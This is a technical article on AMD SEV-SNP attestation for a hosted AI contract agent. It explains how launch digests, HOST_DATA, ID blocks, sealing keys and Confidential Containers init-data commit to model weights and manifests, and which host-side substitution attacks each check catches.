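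In principle, the hypervisor could also load the weights with SNP_LAUNCH_UPDATE, and the launch digest would then identify them without a manifest. A launch page is the same size as a dm-verity block, so the contract agent's 140 GB model would need about 34.2 million digest updates, one for each data block. A 4 MiB firmware image needs 1,024. At an assumed 50 microseconds per update, loading the weights would delay the launch by almost half an hour. The hypervisor can pass memory in 2 MB pages, which reduces the number of commands to about 67,000. This doesn't reduce the hashing, because the secure processor treats each large page as 512 small ones. AMD designed it this way so that the digest doesn't depend on the page size the host uses.

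Another obstacle, besides time, is that the weights often don't fit in the guest's memory. The host could also read them, because the hypervisor supplies the launch pages unencrypted. The launch pages therefore can't include the lease adapter, the system prompt and its salt, or anything else the operator wants to hide from the host. For this reason, SNPGuard deletes the SSH keys (used for remote login) from its unencrypted file system and generates new ones inside the running guest.

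So the launch image should carry a hash of the manifest instead. The operator could store the hash in the initial RAM disk, next to the launcher. The command line is more convenient, because the operator can then use the same RAM disk for every release and change only one value:

```
console=ttyS0 ro contract_agent.manifest_sha256=6b1f…
```

At startup, the launcher reads the manifest's expected 32-byte hash from the kernel command line, then fetches the manifest from the host's disk and hashes it. If the hashes match, the launcher uses the manifest to check everything else. The 32-byte hash therefore commits to 140 GB of weights, and the secure processor has one short table to hash.

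### Tinfoil's chain from weights to public log

Tinfoil runs a commercial service on this principle. Its manifest is a file called tinfoil-config.yml, and a release goes through these steps:

1. Tinfoil packs the weights and writes their root hash into the configuration file, which also sets the version of the guest image and the resources the guest gets.
2. Tinfoil commits the file to a public repository on GitHub. The file's SHA-256 hash goes on the kernel command line.
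3. When Tinfoil tags a new release, an automated workflow on GitHub builds the guest image and calculates the measurements that a correct launch should produce.
4. The workflow signs these measurements and publishes them through Sigstore, a public service for signing software, which records them in a log that anyone can read and nobody can quietly edit.
5. When the guest starts, its boot process hashes the configuration file on the disk and compares the result with the command line.
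6. The boot process mounts the weights with dm-verity, using the root hash from the configuration file, and then starts the model server.

Before a client sends any data, Tinfoil's client-side software compares the measurement in the guest's attestation report with the one in the Sigstore record.

If Tinfoil sent the expected 48-byte digest privately to each customer, it could give the law firm one value and an auditor another. With a public log, both can look up the same entry. The signature also identifies the workflow that produced the measurements, which ties them to a particular public repository. Tinfoil can still publish a bad release, but the log leaves a record of it that people can find and examine.

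Suppose Tinfoil hosted the contract agent's base model, and the laboratory that made the model published a new revision in which one byte of one weight file is different. If the guest boots through QEMU's hash table, the change spreads like this:

1. The data block with that byte has a new hash, and so does one hash block on each of the four levels above it. (In Tinfoil's format a new revision also gets a new salt, so in practice every hash in the tree changes.) The root hash is different either way.
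2. The configuration file contains the new root hash, so the SHA-256 hash of the file changes.
3. The command line contains the hash of the file, so the hash of the command line in the firmware's table changes.
4. The page with the table has a new hash. The digest changes at that page and at every page the hypervisor loads after it.
5. The workflow publishes a new expected measurement, and the old one stays in the log.

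The firmware code, the kernel and the initial RAM disk are the same as before, so comparing the two versions of the configuration file shows which lines changed the digest.

Whether the law firm notices the update depends on where it gets the expected digest. If the firm saved last month's digest, the new guest fails the comparison until someone at the firm approves the change. Tinfoil's router, which forwards requests to the guests that run the models, looks up the latest release in the model's repository and accepts the measurement published there, so the new weights go into service without approval from anyone outside Tinfoil, though the update appears in the log.

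A dishonest host would change the weights without publishing anything. To avoid detection at one stage, it has to falsify the next thing in the chain, until it reaches the digest:

| What the host changes | What happens |
|---|---|
| The weights | The kernel returns a read error when the server reads an altered block |
| The weights and the configuration file | The boot process finds that the file doesn't match the command line |
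| Also the command line | The firmware finds that the command line doesn't match its table, and refuses to boot |
| Also the table | The guest runs, but its launch digest differs from the published one |

In the first three cases, the host hasn't changed anything the secure processor measures, so the launch digest matches the expected value and the guest has to detect the substitution. The client has to detect it only in the last case, and will miss it without comparing the digest to the expected value.

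### Predicting the digest

The law firm's auditor may not want to rely on the operator or GitHub for the expected value. The auditor can calculate it on an ordinary computer without AMD hardware, because nothing secret or random goes into the digest. According to Asad and colleagues, a program called sev-snp-measure takes the firmware, kernel, initial RAM disk, command line and number of virtual processors, and computes the digest a launch with them should produce.

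The launch digest also depends on the number of virtual processors, because each one has a page of starting registers that the secure processor hashes. A guest with 32 virtual processors therefore has a different digest from one with 16, even if they run identical software. The digest can also depend on the processor generation, because an x86 processor by convention starts with its model number in a register. An operator that offers the contract agent in three sizes on two generations may need to publish six digests for one manifest. It should also explain why there are six, because readers could otherwise mistake them for six different services.

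Small details of the launch can also cause a mismatch:

- QEMU hashes the command line together with the zero byte that marks its end, as Bottomley, in *sev/i386*, the 2021 change that added the hash table to QEMU, specifies. An auditor who hashes only the visible text gets the wrong value.
- The Linux hypervisor always places the register pages at one fixed address. Singh's code rejects any other address, because the guest would start normally but with an unexpected digest.
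- QEMU's documentation, *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)*, contains a formula with a single SHA-256 hash over the firmware, the table and the register pages. It applies to two older versions of AMD's technology. For an SEV-SNP guest, it doesn't even give a value of the right length.

The calculation shows which binary files belong to a digest. To find out what those files do, the auditor will usually want to read source code, and then needs to know that it produces exactly these binaries. This requires a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets a byte-for-byte identical file. Asad and colleagues list some common reasons why builds aren't reproducible: a compiler that doesn't always give the same output, a software library whose version isn't fixed, or a timestamp in the finished file. Tinfoil says its guest image is reproducible, and it also uses a fixed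 firmware version.

If a build is not reproducible, the auditor can still download the operator's binaries and predict the digest from them. The prediction will match, so the firm will know that the guest started with those binaries. But the firm may learn little about the guest from the auditor's review of the source code, since the binaries could include code missing from the source, such as an instruction to copy every contract to an outside server.

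### Refusing to launch anything else

So far, a wrong digest has no consequences until someone reads the report. The ID block lets the guest's owner, in this case the operator, tell the secure processor in advance which digest to expect. It is a 96-byte structure with the expected digest, the expected policy, two identifiers that the owner can choose freely and a version number. The owner signs it and gives it to the host, which passes it to the secure processor with SNP_LAUNCH_FINISH. (In QEMU, two options called id-block and id-auth hold the block and its signature.)

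The secure processor compares the expected digest and policy with the actual ones and verifies the signature. If the digests differ, the command fails with BAD_MEASUREMENT, and the guest never executes an instruction. Since the policy is part of the block, the policy check also stops a launch that has the right pages but debugging switched on.

The ID block is optional and the hypervisor supplies it, so it only partly protects against a malicious hypervisor, which is the purpose Asad and colleagues give for it. Such a hypervisor can still run a modified guest until someone checks its report, by leaving out the block or signing its own. The firm can tell from the report whether the operator's key was used, because the report contains a hash of the public key that verified the block, or zeros if there was no block. Until somebody has checked a report, a modified guest should have no contracts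 or model keys anyway. The block is more useful against mistakes, for example if the operator's deployment software combines the new command line with last month's kernel.

Verifiers can also accept any guest whose ID block carries the operator's signature, instead of keeping a list of acceptable digests. The operator can then release new manifests, or offer more machine sizes, without telling anyone. This is convenient inside one company, but it wouldn't protect the law firm, because the operator could sign a block for a guest with cheaper weights and the firm's check would still succeed. The firm should compare the digest itself, or have an auditor hold the signing key and sign only the manifests it has reviewed.

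The ID block has no HOST_DATA field, so the secure processor can enforce a particular manifest at launch only if the launch digest covers it.

### Clouds that measure only their own firmware

Everything above assumes that the host will load firmware the operator chooses. In June 2024, Wilke and Scopelliti reported that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud did not let customers choose the firmware for their confidential virtual machines, so SNPGuard's method did not fully work on any of the three.

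When the cloud provider supplies the firmware, the digest may cover only the firmware and the starting registers. Suppose the operator moves the contract agent to such a cloud. The firmware boots the kernel and launcher from the operator's disk, but the digest covers neither. A customer with a different disk, on a machine of the same size, would have the same digest. The law firm would receive a genuine report with the expected digest. From the digest, it could conclude that the provider's firmware had started on an AMD processor, but nothing about the model.

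Even that conclusion requires some way to identify the firmware. Wilke and Scopelliti criticised Azure because its attestation relied on closed-source software that customers could not inspect. Customers therefore had to trust the cloud provider, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

An operator should check whether its cloud provider currently accepts custom firmware before designing a service around the launch digest, because providers change their products often. If the provider doesn't accept it, the provider's own firmware might still check the kernel against a measured table, but the operator would also need a copy of that firmware to predict the digest.

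An operator that can't get either can rent a whole physical server and run QEMU there. This doesn't weaken the firm's position, since the digest is meant to be reliable even if whoever runs the hypervisor is dishonest. The operator can also use a vTPM, a software security chip inside the guest, to record what the firmware starts next. If the provider lets customers set HOST_DATA, the operator can put the manifest's hash there, but the guest then needs measured software to check the manifest against that hash.

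## How does HOST_DATA commit to a manifest, and who has to check it?

The operator can also leave the manifest out of the launch digest and have the host pass the manifest's hash to the secure processor in the 32-byte HOST_DATA field. That field doesn't affect the launch digest, so the operator can use one guest image, with one digest, for any number of manifests. But the host, which is untrusted in this design, chooses the value.

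### From the host's command to the report

The hypervisor supplies HOST_DATA in bytes 32 to 63 of the input block for SNP_LAUNCH_FINISH, the command that ends a launch. AMD describes it as opaque data that the firmware does not interpret. The secure processor stores the value in the guest's context, an encrypted page that also holds the guest's keys and settings. It then copies the value into each report at bytes 192 to 223, counting from zero (offset C0h), directly after the launch digest. The signature covers the report up to byte 671, so changing HOST_DATA in a finished report invalidates the signature.

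(These offsets are from revision 1.57 of AMD's specification, dated January 2025. An archive at kib.kiev.ua lists a revision 1.59 with a file date of August 2026, so anyone writing a program to read reports should check the layout there.)

The command has a flag for whether the host supplied an ID block, but none for HOST_DATA. If the host supplies nothing, the report contains 32 zero bytes, just as if the host had supplied zeros.

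In QEMU, the operator sets the field with an option called host-data, which takes the 32 bytes as base64 text. For the empty manifest `{}`, the values are:

```
SHA-256 hash in hexadecimal:
44136fa355b3678a1146ad16f7e8649e94fb4fc21fe77e8310c060f61caaff8a

The same 32 bytes in base64:
RBNvo1WzZ4oRRq0W9+hknpT7T8If536DEMBg9hyq/4o=

QEMU option:
-object sev-snp-guest,id=sev0,kernel-hashes=on,
        host-data=RBNvo1WzZ4oRRq0W9+hknpT7T8If536DEMBg9hyq/4o=
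```

Singh's code decodes the text and reports an error unless the result is exactly 32 bytes long. This catches the easy mistake of pasting in the 64 hexadecimal digits. Every hexadecimal digit is also a valid base64 character, so QEMU would decode them as base64 and get 48 bytes. A SHA-384 hash doesn't fit either, because it is 48 bytes long. An operator whose tools produce SHA-384 hashes can compute a SHA-256 hash for this field or keep the first 32 bytes of the longer hash. Both are safe, since finding two manifests with the same 32 bytes would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts. The launcher and the law firm have to follow the same rule, though.

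QEMU passes the value to KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, and KVM passes it to the secure processor. Lendacky (2022), in *KVM*, a review of an early draft of the KVM code, pointed out that the draft accepted the 32 bytes from QEMU but never copied them into the command for the secure processor. On a host running that draft, the guest would have started without an error, and its reports would have shown zeros in the field. An operator should therefore check the field in a real report from each platform before relying on it. A default launch doesn't test this, because the basic configuration in *i386/sev*, the change that introduced SEV-SNP guests to QEMU, supplies no data for attestation.

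HOST_DATA isn't in the guest's memory, so the launcher asks the secure processor for a report on its own guest and reads the value from bytes 192 to 223. The request and reply pass through the hypervisor, but the host can't forge the reply because both are encrypted with a key that the secure processor placed in the guest's secrets page during launch. The launcher must not accept a report from the host, because the host could choose a report on another guest that has a valid AMD signature and a HOST_DATA value matching the manifest.

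### What the launcher compares and what the firm compares

The contract agent's launcher copies the manifest from the host's disk into encrypted memory, hashes the copy, and stops if the hash differs from HOST_DATA. The law firm compares two fields of the report with values it already has. HOST_DATA should match the hash of the manifest it approved, and MEASUREMENT should match the digest of the guest image that contains the launcher.

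Let *m* be the manifest that the guest uses and *m*\* the one that the firm approved. The launcher continues only if SHA-256(*m*) = HOST_DATA, and the firm continues only if HOST_DATA = SHA-256(*m*\*). If both continue, the two hashes are equal, and since nobody can find two different manifests with the same hash, *m* and *m*\* are the same. The firm can't observe the launcher's comparison. Its evidence that the comparison took place is the launch digest and somebody's reading of the launcher's code.

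Four cases show what each comparison is for:

| What the host does | What catches it | What happens without that check |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers the approved manifest and supplies its hash | Nothing to catch | The service works as it should |
| Supplies the approved hash but delivers another manifest | The launcher finds that the manifest doesn't match HOST_DATA | The guest runs the other manifest, and its report looks perfect |
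| Delivers another manifest and supplies that manifest's hash | The firm finds that HOST_DATA isn't the approved hash | The firm sends its contracts to a service it never approved |
| Supplies the approved hash but starts an image whose launcher skips the comparison | The firm finds that MEASUREMENT isn't the expected digest | The host can run any manifest under the approved hash |

With an honest host, a launch succeeds even if the developers forgot all three comparisons, so a successful launch does not show that they are implemented. The operator has to test them by delivering a manifest with one byte changed, launching with the hash of a different manifest, and starting an image with an altered launcher. Each attempt should fail at the point given in the table.

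If the launcher's comparison is missing, the firm can't discover this from any report. The digest matches the expected value because the operator published the faulty launcher, and HOST_DATA is correct because the host copied it from the operator's website. Only someone who reads the launcher's source code, or tests it as above, will find the problem.

A new manifest with a matching hash could be an attack or an ordinary update, in which the operator changes the prompt, publishes the new hash and restarts the guest. The launcher accepts any manifest that matches HOST_DATA, so it can't tell the two apart. The firm has to decide which it is, and it needs to get the approved hash from somewhere other than the guest, for example from its auditor.

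The operator's own key broker also has to check both the launch digest and HOST_DATA. If it ignores HOST_DATA and releases the key to the lease adapter to any guest with the right launch digest, the host can substitute its own manifest. That manifest can name a server image that sends the decrypted adapter to an outside address, and the host can put the manifest's correct hash in HOST_DATA. The hash matches, so the genuine launcher starts the server. The launch digest is also right, so the broker releases the key and the host gets the adapter.

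*Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes a container service that researchers at Microsoft built on this scheme. The document behind the hash is an execution policy, a list of everything the guest may do. The host still downloads the container images, attaches them to the guest and tells a program inside, the guest agent, which containers to start. The agent carries out an instruction only if the policy allows it, so it refuses to mount a container layer whose dm-verity root hash isn't on the list. Without this check, a compromised host could use these instructions to add a malicious container, and memory encryption wouldn't prevent it. Anyone holding keys to the user's data can refuse to release them unless the guest's report shows both the expected policy hash and the expected measurement of the virtual machine.

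Johnson and colleagues call this an inductive proof. The guest starts in a state that the policy allows, and each permitted action leads to another such state, so a hash fixed at launch also limits what the guest does later. The argument covers only actions that go through the agent. Checking the policy added less than 1% to running times, while the protected virtual machine itself added an average of 13% on a standard set of processor benchmarks.

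They also considered moving the program that gives the instructions into the guest. That would take control away from the cloud provider but give it to the owner of the containers, so a bank's customer would have to trust the bank to run only the expected commands. The law firm has the same problem with the company that operates the contract agent. A policy or manifest fixed at launch restricts the operator as well as the host, provided the firm checks it.

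### The operator's signature doesn't cover the manifest

The ID block, the signed structure in which the operator states the expected launch digest and policy, has no field for HOST_DATA. The host can therefore combine a genuine ID block with any HOST_DATA. The secure processor will still start the guest, because the digest and policy match and the signature is valid. The report will then contain the hash of the operator's public key alongside the hash of a manifest the operator has never seen, so the firm can't take the key as a sign that the operator approved the manifest.

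The operator can also approve the manifest by signing it separately and building the public key into the guest image. The launcher then checks the signature as well as the hash, and rejects any manifest the host made up. But it still accepts every manifest the operator has signed, so the host could supply an old one with a prompt or server that the operator has since corrected. The firm can detect this by comparing HOST_DATA with the hash of the current manifest.

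The hash could also go in the ID block, which contains two 16-byte identifiers, the family ID and the image ID. The operator chooses both freely, and both appear in the report. Together they are exactly as long as a SHA-256 hash. AMD's specification doesn't prevent the operator from splitting the manifest's hash between them, so that the operator's signature covers the hash, and having the launcher check the manifest against these fields instead of HOST_DATA. The operator would then have to sign a new ID block for each manifest and could no longer use the identifiers for their usual purpose. According to Secret Network's *amd sev snp attestation report key fields*, for example, its SecretVM service uses the family ID for the type and size of the virtual machine and the image ID for its software version.

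This variant doesn't save the firm a comparison, because the firm would have to check that the report contains the operator's key before relying on the identifiers.

### Keys that depend on HOST_DATA

HOST_DATA also affects the encryption keys that a guest can get from the secure processor. Suppose the contract agent builds a search index over the firm's documents and stores it, encrypted, on the host's disk. After a restart, the guest needs the same key again, but it has nowhere safe to keep one while it is switched off. The secure processor can derive the key from a secret in the chip and facts about the guest, so the same guest gets the same 32-byte key each time it makes the same request. Encrypting data under such a key is called sealing. On Linux, the guest requests the key through the SNP_GET_DERIVED_KEY interface, and Debian's *sev-guest.rst* lists sealing as one of its uses.

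AMD specifies which inputs go into every key and which go in only if the guest asks for them:

| Always included | Included on request |
|---|---|
| The root key that the guest selects | The launch digest |
| A privilege level | The guest policy |
| HOST_DATA | The family ID and the image ID |
| The owner's public key, if the host supplied an ID block | A security version number for the guest |
| The list of optional inputs that the guest selected | The version of the secure processor's firmware |

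HOST_DATA always goes into the key, but the launch digest goes in only on request. One consequence may surprise an operator, and another can expose the sealed data.

If the operator corrects one word of the system prompt, the manifest's hash changes and the host supplies a different HOST_DATA. HOST_DATA always goes into the guest's key, with no option to exclude it, so the new guest gets a different key and can't open the old search index, even though the guest image hasn't changed.

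The firm would often want this, because a new manifest could name a different model server, which shouldn't automatically get an index of the firm's contracts. If the firm approves the update, the old guest can pass the index on. The new guest sends the old one a report with both launch fields and, in REPORT_DATA, the hash of a fresh public key. The old guest checks the report and sends back the index, encrypted to that key. If the old guest has already stopped, the operator can restart it on the same chip with the old manifest and its hash, and it will get its old key again. A simpler approach is to keep the key to the index at a key broker from the start and have the broker control which guests get it, based on their manifests.

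The host can reuse an old HOST_DATA with a different image. Suppose the launcher requests its key without any optional inputs, and the operator doesn't use an ID block. The host copies the sealed index, writes a small guest image that only requests a key and prints it, and launches that image on the same chip with the same HOST_DATA. The launch digest is different, but it isn't an input to the key derivation, so the secure processor derives the key to the firm's index and returns it to the guest. No verifier is involved, so neither the firm nor the broker can object.

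The launcher can prevent this by including the launch digest in the key derivation. It should also include the guest policy, because otherwise the host could start the genuine image with debugging allowed and read the derived key from the guest's memory. The launcher selects both inputs by setting bits 0 and 3 of the request's GUEST_FIELD_SELECT field, for a value of 0x09. The host's image can't derive the same key by leaving those bits unset, because the selection itself goes into the key.

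The table shows which key a second launch on the same chip can get if neither launch has an ID block and the guest makes the same request both times.

| Second launch | No optional inputs | With launch digest and policy |
|---|---|---|
| Same image, same manifest | Same key | Same key |
| Same image, new manifest and its hash | Different key | Different key |
| Altered image, old HOST_DATA | Same key | Different key |
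| Same image with debugging allowed, old HOST_DATA | Same key | Different key |

A drawback of including the digest is that any change to the guest image, such as a Linux kernel security update, now also produces a new key. So does a change in the number of virtual processors.

An operator that wants to update the image without losing access can use an ID block instead. The operator's public key then goes into every derived key. The host doesn't have the matching private key, so if it omits the block or signs one for its own image with another key, the derived key is different. Every image that the operator signs can get the same derived key if HOST_DATA is the same. The operator should therefore use a separate signing key for test images, especially if it ever signs a block that allows debugging.

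Old images with known flaws still have valid ID blocks, so the host can launch them again. To protect newer data from these images, the operator raises the security version number in the ID block with each important fix. A guest can request keys for its own version number or a lower one, but not a higher one. A guest with version 5 can therefore open data that version 4 sealed and seal new data under version 5, and the host can't open that new data by starting version 4 again.

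All of this assumes the guest restarts on the same chip. By default, the derived key depends on the chip's signing key, so the guest can't read its sealed data if the cloud provider starts it on another server. The guest can select a different root key that moves with it during migration. But the secure processor generates that root key at random for each launch, unless a migration agent supplies one, so it doesn't help after an ordinary restart. For a service that moves between servers, a key broker is usually the better choice.

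An operator that commits to the manifest through the launch digest needs to be just as careful, because its guest's HOST_DATA is probably all zeros. If the guest also has no ID block and requests keys without optional inputs, any other guest on the same chip with all-zero HOST_DATA and no ID block can derive the same keys, including one that belongs to another customer of the cloud provider.

### Moving a running guest to another server

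HOST_DATA normally stays the same when a host moves a running guest to another server, but this depends on the migration method. In the usual method, a migration agent, which is a separate confidential virtual machine tied to the guest at launch, transfers the guest's context. The context includes HOST_DATA and the launch digest, and the secure processor on the new server adopts both.

An honest migration agent passes on the manifest hash and launch digest unchanged. But the receiving secure processor copies whatever the agent gives it, so a dishonest agent could substitute a different hash or digest. AMD therefore counts the agent as part of what the guest's security depends on, and advises verifiers to check the agent's own report too. The firm can see whether there is an agent to check from the agent identifier in the guest's report. QEMU's default policy for SEV-SNP guests doesn't allow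 a migration agent.

A guest without an agent can also export its own context, which small migration code launched on the new server then takes over. The secure processor takes the launch digest from the old server but keeps the HOST_DATA that the new host supplied. This is the only exception to the rule that HOST_DATA never changes.

A dishonest host could exploit the exception if the guest supports this kind of move. Suppose a guest is running an old manifest that the firm no longer accepts, and the new host supplies the hash of the current manifest when the guest moves over. The launcher doesn't catch the mismatch because it made its comparison on the old server and doesn't run again. The guest's reports now show the right digest and hash, but it still runs the old prompt and the old model server.

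The migration code can close this gap by comparing HOST_DATA on both servers before it takes over the context. An operator that doesn't need such moves can leave the migration code out of the image. The host can't force the export, because the guest has to request it from its highest privilege level.

### Choosing between HOST_DATA and the launch digest

Both routes need a measured launcher that hashes the manifest. They differ mainly in what the operator and the firm must do when something changes.

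| | Hash in the launch digest | Hash in HOST_DATA |
|---|---|---|
| Who can authorise a manifest | The verifier, or the operator by signing an ID block | The verifier, or the operator by signing the manifest for the launcher to check |
| What the secure processor can enforce | The manifest's hash, through the ID block | Nothing about the manifest |
| What the firm compares, besides the policy | The digest | The digest and HOST_DATA |
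| After a change of manifest | A new digest for every machine type | One new hash |
| After a change of guest image | New digests for every manifest | New digests, but the same manifest hashes |
| Sealed data after a change of manifest | Readable, unless the digest is part of the key | Unreadable |

Putting manifest hashes in the launch digest requires more reference values than putting them in HOST_DATA. The contract agent runs on six machine types, with three sizes on each of two processor generations. If the operator maintained 50 manifests, say one per client firm, and put their hashes in the launch digest, it would have to publish 6 × 50 = 300 digests. With HOST_DATA it would publish six digests and 50 hashes, or 56 values in all. A kernel security update would replace all 300 digests in the first case and six in the second.

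A verifier that accepts any of the six digests with any of the 50 hashes accepts all 300 combinations, and some of them may be unsafe. For example, an old launcher might ignore a new manifest entry that restricts the agent's tools. If so, the operator has to withdraw the old digests or state which manifests each image may run. A law firm should in any case accept only the hash of its own manifest.

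Because HOST_DATA and the launch digest are separate values, different people can be responsible for each. A specialist company can maintain the guest image, and an auditor can review its launcher once and approve the digests. The operator can then write new manifests without changing the image, and the auditor only has to review the manifests. If the launch digest is used to commit to the manifest instead, the auditor can still review only the lines that changed, but has to recalculate the digests each time to confirm that nothing else changed.

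Existing services differ in where they commit to the workload. Secret Network includes the file that lists a customer's containers in the launch digest, along with the firmware, kernel and root file system, so customers with different containers have different digests. Contrast, confidential-container software from Edgeless Systems, puts the hash of a policy in HOST_DATA, according to the company's *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*. IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft standard for exchanging reference values, gives HOST_DATA its own entry, so a publisher can state the expected hash separately from the expected launch digest.

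For a contract agent with a single manifest and a few releases a year, the launch digest is probably the better place to commit to the manifest. The firm has one fewer comparison that it could forget to make, and the ID block stops the launch if the operator has combined the wrong files. HOST_DATA becomes attractive when an operator runs many agents on one image or changes prompts every week.

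## How do confidential containers use init-data?

HOST_DATA suits an operator who runs many workloads on one guest image, and confidential containers are designed for that arrangement. Many companies run their containers with Kubernetes, which starts containers on a pool of servers and replaces the ones that fail. Kubernetes groups related containers into a pod, and a confidential-container service gives each pod its own confidential virtual machine. These machines can all start from the same guest image, which holds a Linux kernel and some management programs. Each machine loads its containers after boot, so the launch digest is the same whether the pod runs the contract agent or a web shop.

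The Confidential Containers project, which develops open-source software for such services, warns that two pods can therefore produce interchangeable reports, even if different parties operate them. It calls the resulting attack an "evidence factory". If the law firm checked only the launch digest, an attacker could start a pod on the same guest image, request a report with their own connection key in REPORT_DATA, and pose as the contract agent. The report would be genuine and contain the expected digest. Slides from a 2025 talk at FOSDEM, an open-source developer conference, describe the remedy. The image stays generic, and the host passes each workload's configuration to the guest at launch and puts the configuration's hash in HOST_DATA.

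The project builds on Kata Containers, open-source software that runs each pod in a small virtual machine. Inside the guest, a system program called the Kata agent (not an AI agent) creates the containers on instructions from the Kata runtime on the host. Trustee, the project's verification service, checks attestation reports and releases keys to guests that pass. The configuration document is called init-data.

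### The format

The *Initdata Specification* requires three fields: a version, a hash algorithm and a set of named texts. For the contract agent, a shortened document could look like this:

```toml
version = "0.1.0"
algorithm = "sha256"

[data]
"aa.toml" = '''
[token_configs.kbs]
url = "<address of the key broker>"
'''
"cdh.toml" = '''
[kbc]
name = "cc_kbc"
url = "<address of the key broker>"
'''
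"policy.rego" = '''
package agent_policy
default ExecProcessRequest := false
…
'''
"contract-agent.json" = '''{"adapters":[{"name":"leases", …'''
```

Init-data has only one version so far, 0.1.0. The hash algorithm can be SHA-256, SHA-384 or SHA-512. The specification allows JSON and YAML as well as TOML, but Confidential Containers' *Init-Data* prescribes TOML because the operator can paste whole files between triple quotes. A configuration file inside a JSON document would need an escape code for every quotation mark and line break.

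The first two entries configure the guest's Attestation Agent, which obtains evidence for verifiers, and its Confidential Data Hub, which fetches keys and downloads and decrypts container images. Both need the address of the key broker. This address isn't secret, but as *Policing a Sandbox* explains, the workload's confidentiality depends on the integrity of the address. If the host could change it, the guest might fetch its system prompt or a disk key from a broker that the host runs. The host also controls the network and can impersonate the broker at its genuine address, so the operator should include the broker's certificate too.

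The third entry is the agent policy, a set of rules in a language called Rego. The Kata agent checks each request from the host against these rules before carrying it out. Without them, an administrator could use `kubectl exec`, the Kubernetes command for running a program inside a container, to read the firm's contracts. The policy has to apply for as long as the guest runs, because a host could add containers after a one-time check. *Confidential Container Groups* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2024) describes a host that starts the expected containers, waits until a verifier has accepted the report and released its data, and then adds a malicious one. Putting more data in the report would not prevent this, because the verifier has already read it.

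The last entry in the example is the operator's own addition, and none of the standard programs use it.

### Which bytes enter the hash

The hash covers the whole TOML file, including the version line, the algorithm line, comments and the final line break. The specification's rule for computing the digest hashes the entire document, although another passage mentions a digest of the data fields. Converting the file from TOML to JSON therefore changes the hash.

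The operator compresses the file with gzip and encodes it as base64 text before adding it to the pod description. Neither step affects the hash, which is computed from the uncompressed file. A command in Red Hat's *initdata handling for bare metal*, a report of an error in the company's documentation, recomputes the hash from a pod description by decoding the base64 text, decompressing the result and hashing the decompressed file. The hash is therefore the same even if two versions of gzip compress the file differently.

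If the operator chooses SHA-384 or SHA-512, the host puts only the first 32 bytes of the hash in HOST_DATA. The hash in Red Hat's example would be shortened like this:

```
SHA-384 hash of the document (48 bytes):
889abf4718f037e38d74464c11e7c91a6e9890b5546409e1e7df9de7a51ca931
52bf847bd2440328e90adb18b150ed67

HOST_DATA (the first 32 bytes):
889abf4718f037e38d74464c11e7c91a6e9890b5546409e1e7df9de7a51ca931
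```

Intel TDX has a 48-byte field for the same purpose. It holds either a full SHA-384 hash or a SHA-256 hash followed by 16 zero bytes.

An auditor who sees 32 bytes in the report and assumes they are the document's SHA-256 hash will compute a value unrelated to the shortened one. Choosing SHA-256 from the start is simplest on SEV-SNP.

The init-data document names its own hash algorithm, so the guest has to parse that line before it can verify the document. A host can't exploit this by naming another algorithm, because the line is part of the hashed text. A system that always uses SHA-256 can avoid parsing unverified text before checking the hash.

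### From the pod description to a released key

The document passes through these steps:

1. The operator compresses and encodes the file and adds it to the pod description as an annotation, a free-form label that Kubernetes passes along. Its name is `io.katacontainers.config.hypervisor.cc_init_data`.
2. Kubernetes assigns the pod to a server. The Kata runtime there recovers the document and hashes it.
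3. The runtime starts the guest, with the hash as HOST_DATA.
4. The runtime delivers the document to the guest. The specification leaves the method to each project.
5. The Attestation Agent hashes the document and compares the result with HOST_DATA. If they differ, the pod fails to start.
6. The programs in the guest read their entries, and the Kata agent applies the policy to the host's requests.
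7. When a container needs a secret, the Confidential Data Hub asks Trustee for it, and the Attestation Agent supplies the evidence.

According to Confidential Containers, Trustee includes an attestation service that validates the hardware evidence, a service that supplies reference values to the attestation service, and a key broker that decides whether to release the secret.

The attestation service checks that the init-data matches the hash in the signed evidence, but a document written by the host can also pass this check. The service then puts facts about the init-data into a signed token for the key broker. The broker's resource policy, a set of rules for releasing secrets, determines which init-data is approved. The operator should write a rule that releases the lease adapter's key only if the token contains an approved init-data hash. In Red Hat's example, which uses a TDX guest, the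 token's `init_data` field contains the full 48-byte hash. On SEV-SNP the field might contain the shortened hash, so an operator who uses SHA-384 there should look at a real token before writing the rule.

These rules protect the operator's secrets. The law firm doesn't run Trustee, and the company behind the contract agent probably does, so the firm or its auditor still has to compare HOST_DATA with an approved value. The auditor needs the complete init-data document because the hash alone doesn't show what the agent policy permits.

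### How the contract agent's manifest fits in

The specification allows any name in the data section, so the operator can add the whole manifest as an entry, as in the example above. HOST_DATA then commits to the manifest together with the agent policy and the broker's address. Its value is the hash of the whole init-data document, not of the manifest, so it changes whenever any entry changes. The operator still needs the launcher, because the standard programs aren't written to use a tokenizer hash or a dm-verity root hash from this entry.

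The agent policy can enforce part of the manifest without a launcher. A sample policy from Confidential Containers allows the host to create containers only from one image, identified by its digest, and to run only one extra command, `whoami`. This sample would be too permissive for a model server. A request to create a container includes a list of storage items, and the rule requires only that at least one of them be the approved image. It doesn't restrict the other items, the server's command line or its environment variables. The Kata agent would therefore let the host start the approved model server with a flag that compresses the weights, or attach a second directory with different weights. The operator also has to list the permitted commands and mounts.

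Writing such rules by hand is tedious, but the genpolicy tool can generate them from the pod description. *Deep Dive*, an article on Microsoft's version, divides a generated policy into rules, default values and data. The rules are the same for every pod, so an auditor can study them once and then concentrate on each release's defaults and data.

According to Edgeless Systems' *Policies*, the policies that the company's Contrast software generates fix the container image, the command and its arguments. They reject unexpected environment variables, extra processes and input typed into a running container. They don't check the contents of any volume other than the container's own root file system. This is a serious gap for an AI service, because operators usually keep weights on a separate volume and often put a prompt in a ConfigMap, which is configuration that Kubernetes stores and attaches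 to the container as a file. The host can edit such a prompt without changing HOST_DATA.

The table shows how the work divides for the contract agent if the operator uses policies like these.

| Part of the workload | What the standard components enforce | What the operator has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Server image | Only the listed digest | Nothing |
| Server flags | Only the listed command and arguments | Nothing |
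| Environment variables | No unexpected ones | A check that none are missing |
| Tokenizer, adapters and tool definitions | Their integrity, if they are inside the image | A hash check in the launcher, if they are on a volume |
| Weights on a volume | Nothing about their contents | dm-verity with the root hash from the manifest |
| System prompt in a ConfigMap | Nothing about its contents | A comparison with the salted hash |

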